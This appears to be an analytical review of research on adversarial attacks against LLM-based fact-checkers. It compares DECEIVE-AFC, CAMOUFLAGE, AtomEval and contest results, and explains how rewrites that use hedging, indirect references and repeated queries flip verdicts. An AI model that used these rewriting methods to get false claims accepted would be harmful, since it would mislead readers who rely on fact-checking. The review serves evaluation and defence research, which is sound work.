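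Comparing success rates slightly overstates DECEIVE-AFC's advantage over character-level attacks. Its rates on HiSS and DEFAME are close to the relative fall in accuracy, but the published rates for character-level attacks are much closer to the fall in percentage points, which is a smaller number. In relative terms, the character-level attacks reduced the three systems' accuracy by 5% to 16%, and DECEIVE-AFC reduced it by 20% to 32%. DECEIVE-AFC still did more damage on every system, but it had up to ten rounds to improve each claim, while the character-level changes were not tuned this way.

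The errors leaned in different directions on different systems. If "positive" claims are the true ones, the published precision and recall imply these error rates:

| Error | Substitute, before | Substitute, after | HiSS, before | HiSS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim rejected | 15% | 60% | 29% | 40% |
| False claim accepted | 4% | 25% | 17% | 36% |

The attack mostly discredited true claims on the substitute, as random persuasion techniques did with RoBERTa, but on HiSS it did more to get false claims accepted. An attacker who practises on one system therefore can't be sure which kind of error the rewrites will cause on another.

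### A looser check at the end

While the agents were refining a claim, a rewrite had to score at least 0.85 for similarity to the original, and an NLI model had to classify each version as implying the other. For the final count, Ou and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 and required only that the two versions not contradict each other. People reviewed the rewrites that passed only the looser test.

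Two claims can be compatible and still deserve different verdicts, as when the template changed "directed" to "was involved in the production of". A reviewer would probably catch a change like that. Speculative phrasing is harder to judge, because a claim that something may have happened is easier to defend than a claim that it did. The paper doesn't report how many successes relied on the looser test or how often reviewers disagreed, so it is hard to tell how much this matters.

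One of the team's experiments shows how easily this kind of search drifts from the original claim. When they switched off the module that detects changes in meaning, the agents reversed 43.3% of verdicts, but nearly half of those reversals failed even the looser check, leaving a success rate of 23.1%. With the module on, about 13% of reversals failed that check.

### A broken lookup or a wrong judgement

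Ou and colleagues attribute the substitute's high initial accuracy to the fact that it can often find a published fact-check containing the original claim and its verdict. When it does, it has little left to judge. A rewritten claim may fool the model just because the search no longer finds that article.

This would still be a real weakness. *Attacks by Content* (2025) recommends consulting earlier fact-checks to protect AI agents. This works very well in practice because misleading claims often recur, although researchers regard it as "cheating" because a new claim may not have an earlier fact-check. Breaking the lookup would therefore help someone recycling an old hoax, but for a new hoax there would be no earlier fact-check to find, and the substitute's 33-point fall could greatly overstate what rewording adds.

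DeVerna and Yan found with PolitiFact's summaries that ready-made answers can matter a great deal. Later reporting can help even without a fact-check. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) excluded evidence that came from fact-checking sites and compared accuracy with and without pages published after the claim. On AVeriTeC, the later pages raised accuracy from 78.2% to 84.4%. They attribute 3.1 points of that gain to hindsight, rather than all of it, because the set without later pages also had less evidence.

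Models can also answer from memory. Lu and Setiawan asked Qwen3-14B to judge claims without evidence, then replaced the names with placeholders. The share of true claims it accepted fell from 42% to 13%. They interpret this as evidence that the model had memorised outcomes, but placeholders could also make a claim impossible to verify. Nobody could confirm, for example, that an unnamed country has developed a vaccine against an unnamed disease. DECEIVE-AFC's indirect references are a fairer test because a reader can still work out who or what they refer to.

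Ou and colleagues see the systems' explanations as evidence of disrupted reasoning, because they differed more from the originals after successful attacks than after failed ones. But a system would also give a different explanation if it had found different pages or changed its verdict for any reason, so the difference doesn't show whether the system judged the evidence wrongly or its search failed.

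A direct test would repeat the attack with fact-checking sites blocked. *OpenFC* (2026) describes such a blocklist for training and testing a fact-checker. The list blocks dedicated sites such as PolitiFact and the fact-checking sections of newspapers but leaves ordinary reporting accessible. If the attack did much less damage with these sites blocked, broken lookups would be the main cause. DEFAME's 25-point fall from a lower starting accuracy suggests that there are other causes too, but we don't know how often DEFAME had been finding published verdicts.

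Recording whether the right evidence reached the model would also help. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) did this for 293 unaltered claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, using a model with 9 billion parameters. In small collections built from the annotated evidence, one search found a complete set of evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that needed it. Of the 34 wrong NOT ENOUGH INFO verdicts, 33 arose after the model had received all the evidence. The model declined to decide in 15 of these cases, and the system's validation rules overturned its decision in the other 18.

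With the full collections, accuracy after a single search was 17 to 29 points lower, and repeated searches did not recover the loss. More searching is therefore not an obvious defence against misleading wording, although a larger model might use the extra searches better.

### CAMOUFLAGE and repeated attempts

*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany and Chiang, 2025) describes an earlier attack that tested rewritten claims directly on the systems it targeted. One GPT-4o agent rewrote each claim, and another revised the first agent's instructions after a failure. The agents could query the target up to ten times per claim and received only its true-or-false answer.

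The team used 500 political claims from LIAR-New, a dataset drawn from PolitiFact. Perplexity's Sonar is a commercial model with web search. Verifact and ICL, adapted from academic systems, combine Google Search with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2-VL-72B. ClaimBuster is one of the oldest automated fact-checkers.

| System | Accuracy before | Best older attack | CAMOUFLAGE | CAMOUFLAGE after simplification |
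|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 1.2% | 20.0% | 10.4% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.2% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.9% | 30.4% | 10.6% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 26.6% | 97.0% | 58.3% |

The last three columns are attack success rates. ClaimBuster's 97.0% is not representative of the others, because ClaimBuster often answered "not enough info" to rewritten claims and the team counted that answer as an error. Without ClaimBuster, the average success rate drops from 46.9% to 30.2%. Bethany and Chiang acknowledge that the older attacks, which mostly swap words or characters, were also at a disadvantage because they were tuned on a RoBERTa model trained to imitate the targets.

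About 85% of LIAR-New's claims are false, so most successful attacks on the other three systems probably got a false claim accepted as true. This is what someone spreading misinformation would want, which makes these results more worrying than a similar success rate on a balanced dataset.

The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and harder to read. They also used more hedging words, such as "reportedly", "might" and "potentially". Like speculative phrasing in DECEIVE-AFC, these words can make a false claim true, because someone can "reportedly" have done something they never did. The team set strict thresholds for the automatic checks using 200 pairs that three people had judged. No rewrite that people rejected passed all the checks, but this result comes from the same 200 pairs, and the annotators' guidelines allowed differences in style and level of detail. The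 annotators' agreement on whether the rewrites kept the original meaning was 0.61 (Fleiss' kappa).

Repeated attempts can also succeed by luck. Pavlíček and colleagues found that the same request sometimes received a different verdict. If a system had a 2% chance of changing its answer each time, ten independent tries would produce at least one change on about 18% of claims ($1 - 0.98^{10}$). Luck probably doesn't explain the result on Perplexity, because the older attacks could also query it up to ten times and succeeded on at most 1.2% of claims, though few of their rewrites may have passed the checks. Luck is also less of a concern for DECEIVE-AFC's results on its three targets, because the agents couldn't use those systems' answers to select rewrites.

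As a defence, the team had GPT-4o restate each claim in plain language before passing it to the fact-checker. This cut the attacks' success rate roughly in half on Perplexity and Verifact and by about two thirds on ICL. Few defences for systems of this kind have been tested, and Ou and colleagues only propose theirs. However, the attacks were not developed against simplified claims, and simplification may have helped partly by removing hedges that had changed the claim's meaning.

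### False claims that nobody tuned

Current chatbots do fairly well on false stories that nobody has reworded to fool them. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test by NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. They turned 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran into 30 questions. Half asked neutrally whether something had happened, and the other half assumed that it had, as in "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?"

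*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a mid-July 2026 test in which researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, about foreign propaganda narratives. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time and failed to challenge them at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%). For ordinary search engines, the relevant links on the first page offered only false information in 18 of 120 cases (15%).

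The other chatbot answers, nearly a fifth of the total, were muddled. For example, Meta AI presented a fake report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as genuine and stated only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

Some failures may come from bad sources. An attacker doesn't need unusual wording if the search already leads to a false story. NPR found that state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. In another test, NewsGuard found that Copilot had repeated a false claim about a petition against Taiwan's president and cited a fake news site.

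From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, put neutral questions to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing a fact-check and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Without the total number of questions, the error rate can't be calculated or compared with NPR's.

More than 30 of the errors concerned images or video, such as a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window, so they are weak evidence of how the models judge written claims. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. Google said that Full Fact had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel, and that its website debunked the same claims when Google retested them.

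The repeated questions are more informative because they show how models answer once they can look up a published fact-check. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself after the fact-check appeared. Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact when they corrected other errors. But two Gemini models still called a fake image of Earth real, so publishing a fact-check doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

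Abu-Fadel reports that Morgan Wack and other researchers found a similar pattern. Models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. Fact-checkers may choose narratives that are easier to disprove, so their articles may not account for the whole 17-point gap.

None of these tests provides a baseline for DECEIVE-AFC or CAMOUFLAGE, because the claims, questions and scoring all differ. Measuring the effect of rewording would require giving the same chatbot the original and reworded versions of each claim, so subtracting NPR's 7% from CAMOUFLAGE's 20% on Perplexity would not measure it.

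### No adversarial test of the strongest models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an adversarial claim attack on the strongest current models with web search. DECEIVE-AFC used a version of GPT-4o as its practice target, and Ou and colleagues don't name the models inside their three targets. The newest model in the CAMOUFLAGE study dates from early 2025. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) also covers rewrites by agents, but it appeared in April, before the latest models.

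More recent robustness studies don't fill the gap. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) measures how often verdicts change when a language model rewrites scientific claims, but it gives the verification models the evidence instead of having them search for it. *Debate to Deceive* (2026) plants false evidence instead of changing the claim, and the largest model it attacks is Qwen3-32B.

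Better models may well resist the rewrites that make reasoning harder, since GPT-5.4 Pro had little trouble with vague numbers when it had the evidence. They may also be better at working out whom an indirect description refers to and searching for the name. But attackers can use better models too, and both DECEIVE-AFC and CAMOUFLAGE used GPT-4o to write their claims. The published success rates could therefore be too high or too low for cases where the attacker and the verifier both use current models.

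## How many successful attacks keep the original claim

*Reign Over Me* is an American drama film from 2007, so a verifier with this evidence should reject the claim that it dates from 2010. In *AtomEval* (Cen et al., 2026), two language models rewrote that claim, and both rewrites changed a verifier's verdict. GPT-4.1's version keeps the 2010 date and attributes it to "insider reports". Mistral-7B's version gives the year as 2007 and adds that some insiders put the filming in 2005. This second version no longer contains the error the verifier was supposed to catch, so the verifier's new verdict on it is at least partly right.

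The ordinary attack success rate counts successful rewrites whether or not they keep the original claim. Cen and colleagues propose a stricter rate that counts only those that keep it, and they used it to recheck five kinds of rewriting from earlier research.

### Checking a rewrite part by part

The check has three steps:

1. A model trained on hand-annotated examples splits the original claim and the rewrite into small statements, each with a subject, a relation, an object and modifiers. The modifiers are details that can make the statement true or false, such as dates, places, quantities, negations and words like "only".
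2. For each statement in the original, an NLI model judges whether the rewrite implies it. Fixed rules also compare details such as dates and quantities.
3. The rewrite passes only if it preserves every statement in the original.

In the film claim, the subject is *Reign Over Me*, the relation is "is", the object is "film", and the modifiers are "American" and "made in 2010". Mistral's version fails because nobody could recover the year 2010 from it.

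The rewrite has to imply the original, but not the other way around, so an attacker may add material. A false claim keeps its label under this rule, because anything that implies a false statement is itself false. But adding a false detail to a true claim makes the whole claim false, even though the rewrite still implies the original. Cen and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking only REFUTED claims.

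The validity-aware attack success rate (VASR) is then

$$\text{VASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,v_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of claims that the verifier correctly refuted before the attack. For each claim, $s_i$ is 1 if the verifier no longer outputs REFUTED after the rewrite, and $v_i$ is 1 if the rewrite passes the check. Each is 0 otherwise. Leaving out $v_i$ gives the ordinary attack success rate.

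These five rewrites of the film claim and the verdicts on them are invented:

| Rewrite | Verdict | Passes the check | Raw success | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The American film *Reign Over Me* dates from 2010 | SUPPORTED | yes | 1 | 1 |
| *Reign Over Me*, an American film starring Adam Sandler, dates from 2010 | SUPPORTED | yes | 1 | 1 |
| *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2007 | SUPPORTED | no, the year is different | 1 | 0 |
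| *Reign Over Me* is an American film made some years ago | SUPPORTED | no, the year is missing | 1 | 0 |
| 2010 was the year they made the American film *Reign Over Me* | REFUTED | yes | 0 | 0 |

The raw success rate is 4/5, or 80%, and the valid rate is 2/5, or 40%. Multiplying the raw rate by the share of valid rewrites, as in the FEVER 2.0 contest, would give 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. This is higher than 40% because the method doesn't account for the invalid rewrites changing the verdict more often than the valid ones.

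### Raw and valid success

Cen and colleagues took 400 REFUTED claims from FEVER and had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B each rewrite them in five styles, for 4,000 rewrites in total. One style was conversational, and another was compositional, adding further statements, time calculations or ambiguous names as CUNLP had done. The other three mixed in facts from elsewhere, left out or weakened details, or added details that the evidence didn't support. The models had the evidence, but only one try per claim and style and no feedback from a verifier.

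The two verifiers were Gemma 7B and BERT, both fine-tuned on FEVER. Gemma had correctly refuted 375 of the original claims and BERT 331.

Mistral's omission rewrites had the most inflated success rate. They changed Gemma's verdict on 78.40% of the claims (294 rewrites), but only one of those rewrites passed the check for keeping the original claim, which gives a valid rate of 0.27%.

The experiment's design partly explains this extreme result, because the attack removes or weakens details and the check rejects any rewrite that has lost one. Gemma may also have been right to change its verdict in many of these cases. Without its date, the film claim is only that *Reign Over Me* is an American film, which is true.

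GPT-4.1's compositional rewrites were much better. They misled BERT on 189 of its claims (57.10%), and 171 of those successes were valid (51.66% of its claims). An attacker can therefore fool a fine-tuned verifier and still keep the original falsehood. But the same style produced at most 28 valid successes against Gemma, or 7.47% of its claims.

Gemma's advantage may not hold against a more persistent attacker. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* reports that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. Those attacks changed words or characters and could query the target model without limit, which allowed them to adapt to its weaknesses. GPT-4.1, by contrast, had a single attempt and no information about either verifier.

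Cen and colleagues also repaired 40 invalid rewrites that had fooled a verifier, restoring the original claim in each. Only nine of the repaired versions still fooled it. This suggests that most of the 40 had succeeded because their meaning had changed, although the repairs also altered the wording and may have removed some phrases that misled the verifier. With so few examples, the true share of repaired rewrites that still work could be from about 12% to 38%.

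### Why similarity and fluency filters miss the problem

Many attack studies check their rewrites with a similarity score. A model called a sentence encoder turns the original and the rewrite into two lists of numbers, and the score measures how close the lists are. Two sentences about the same film that differ only in the year get a very high score. In *AtomEval*, rewrites had to score at least 0.65 to pass the similarity filter, so a rewrite that changed a fact could easily pass.

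Fluency filters remove clumsy sentences using perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. This was useful when attackers used programs to swap words. But language models write fluently whether they keep a false date, correct it or leave it out, so perplexity hardly distinguishes valid rewrites from invalid ones.

Setting a stricter similarity threshold can help, but it has a major drawback. Morris, Lifland and colleagues examined two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020). One of them, TextFooler, had turned a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant that they agreed. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and the other attack's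 averaged 2.70.

To reach an average of about 4, Morris and colleagues had to raise the sentence similarity threshold to 0.98 and set a stricter limit on word substitutions. They used a different encoder, so 0.98 isn't directly comparable with 0.65. They also added a grammar check. With these changes, TextFooler's success rate on five datasets fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%. Two of the five were natural language inference datasets, the closest to claim verification.

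Some of the lost successes were valid, since a strict filter also blocks good paraphrases that score low. But the experiment shows how much a success rate depends on the filter. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than that of an older attack, GeneticAttack, but when Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both, GeneticAttack did slightly better. Comparing success rates from papers with different validity checks is therefore risky.

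*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* tries to avoid thresholds altogether. Its benchmark, BODEGA, gives a failed attack a score of 0 and a successful one the product of two similarity scores, one for meaning and one for characters. The character score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of single-character edits}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

Changing 2010 to 2007 in "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010." takes two edits in 47 characters, for a score of 0.96. This correction invalidates the attack but barely lowers the score, while a faithful paraphrase with a new word order would score much lower.

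A contest based on this benchmark had the same problem. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how six teams attacked several classifiers, including a RoBERTa verifier that the organisers had trained on FEVER and then on adversarial examples. For each team, annotators judged whether the text kept its meaning in each of 100 successful attacks on this verifier. The last column is the share of verdicts changed multiplied by the share of successes that kept their meaning.

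| Team | Main type of change | Verdicts changed | Automatic meaning score | Meaning kept, human judgement | Estimated valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | Words | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | Words | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
| Palöri | Words | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| TurQUaz | Split words and look-alike characters | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| MMU_NLP | Mostly characters | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
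| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |

TextTrojaners had the highest BODEGA score on this task, but its attacks kept the original claim's meaning least often. Przybyła and colleagues found that OpenFact's system changed key details such as times and places. SINAI's attacks, which used look-alike characters, changed half as many verdicts, but nearly all of the successful ones kept the original meaning.

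BODEGA lets attackers alter the evidence as well as the claim, so the contest doesn't test claim rewriting alone. The annotators' initial agreement was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.52), but disagreement on that scale is unlikely to explain a gap between 7% and 99%.

### How far to trust the automatic check

Cen and colleagues compared their check with the judgement of two experts on 400 rewrites, 40 for each combination of model and style. The experts agreed well with each other (0.84 on the same scale) and settled their differences by discussion or adjudication. The published percentages imply these counts:

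| | Experts: valid | Experts: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Check: passes | 170 | 40 |
| Check: fails | 10 | 180 |

The experts accepted 180 of the 400 rewrites, or 45%, so these models changed the claim more often than they kept it. This figure isn't the share of successful attacks that were valid, because the sample includes rewrites that fooled no verifier.

About 81% of the rewrites that passed were valid (170 of 210), so the check is somewhat lenient, and valid success rates based on it are probably too high. If the same error rates applied to GPT-4.1's compositional rewrites against BERT, the valid rate would be about 42% instead of 51.66%. But for Mistral's omission rewrites, it would rise from 0.27% to about 4%, still far below the raw 78.40%. These corrections are rough because the error rates probably differ between styles.

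Splitting the claims reduced the number of invalid rewrites the check accepted from 110 to 40, out of 220. Judging a whole sentence at once seems to make it easier to overlook one changed detail.

Even the rewrite that *AtomEval* presents as a valid success is debatable, because it hedges much as CAMOUFLAGE's rewrites did. Evidence about the release date can't refute a claim about what insiders reported. GPT-4.1 wrote that the film "was in fact" made that year, which suggests the writer endorses the date, but a cautious FEVER annotator might still choose NOT ENOUGH INFO. A check that accepts such hedges will overstate how many attacks are fair.

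All of the claims, and the examples used to train the model that splits them, come from FEVER, whose short, single-fact claims are easy to split. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss implicit contradictions and errors that appear only when several facts are combined. Some of the claims are also odd targets for disinformation, such as the claim that the actress Sarah Hyland is a brand of hot dog. Rates measured on FEVER claims may not hold for the longer, vaguer statements people make in politics.

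### Whether a vaguer claim is still an attack

*AtomEval* treats a rewrite as a failure if it weakens the original claim, but someone trying to mislead the public might not. Suppose a verifier rejects the advertising claim that a supplement cures diabetes, but accepts the seller's rewrite, which says it "helps people take back control of their diabetes". The rewrite doesn't imply a cure, but some buyers will infer one, so the seller may sell just as many bottles.

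Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the rules for adversarial examples should follow from what a real attacker wants, which supports counting this as an attack. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture heavily, because viewers only need to be able to follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues also distinguish a spammer who needs a particular message to get through a filter from one who would be happy with any message. *AtomEval*'s rule suits an attacker who needs a particular message, but the supplement seller is closer to the spammer who would be happy with any.

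When an attacker makes a false claim vaguer, the verifier may do nothing wrong by not labeling it REFUTED. If the evidence doesn't refute the vaguer version, that label is incorrect. Training a verifier to use it anyway would teach it to reject claims for what they imply, including many honest ones. There would also be no obvious point at which a claim is too vague to reject, since almost any false claim becomes true if an attacker removes enough detail.

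Both arguments are sound, but they concern different failures. The seller has defeated the fact-checking system's purpose of protecting readers, but the verifier may not have made an error. A success rate meant to measure how well a verifier weighs evidence should exclude such cases, while a study of how propaganda gets past moderation should include them and report them separately from rewrites that keep the original claim.

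*AtomEval*'s rule also excludes some real verifier errors. One of its test claims is that *Danger UXB*, a British television series, is a desk. A rewrite that calls the series a piece of furniture fails the check because it is less specific, but it is still false, so a verifier that accepts it has made a mistake. Some of Mistral's 293 rejected omission rewrites could be like this. To find out, annotators would have to give each rewrite a new label instead of only comparing it with the original.

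The labels available to the verifiers add to the uncertainty. The training data that Cen and colleagues list contain only SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims, so the verifiers probably couldn't answer NOT ENOUGH INFO. If so, any change from REFUTED was a change to SUPPORTED, even when the rewritten claim was too vague to verify.

The result can depend heavily on the rule for judging whether a rewrite is valid. In an earlier version of the paper, only a changed relation automatically made a rewrite invalid, while lost or distorted details lowered separate quality scores. Under this rule, more than half of each of the three models' successful omission rewrites were valid. Counting only valid rewrites lowered Qwen2.5-32B's success rate from 55.50% to 52.00%. The earlier version also used a different verifier and different prompts, so the rule may not explain the whole difference from Mistral's 0.27%.

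Reader tests would give firmer grounds for counting vague rewrites as attacks. Researchers could show people either the original claim or the rewrite, then ask when the film came out or whether the supplement cures diabetes. The annotators for *AtomEval* and the CheckThat! contest judged whether the rewrite kept the original meaning, not what a reader would believe after reading it.
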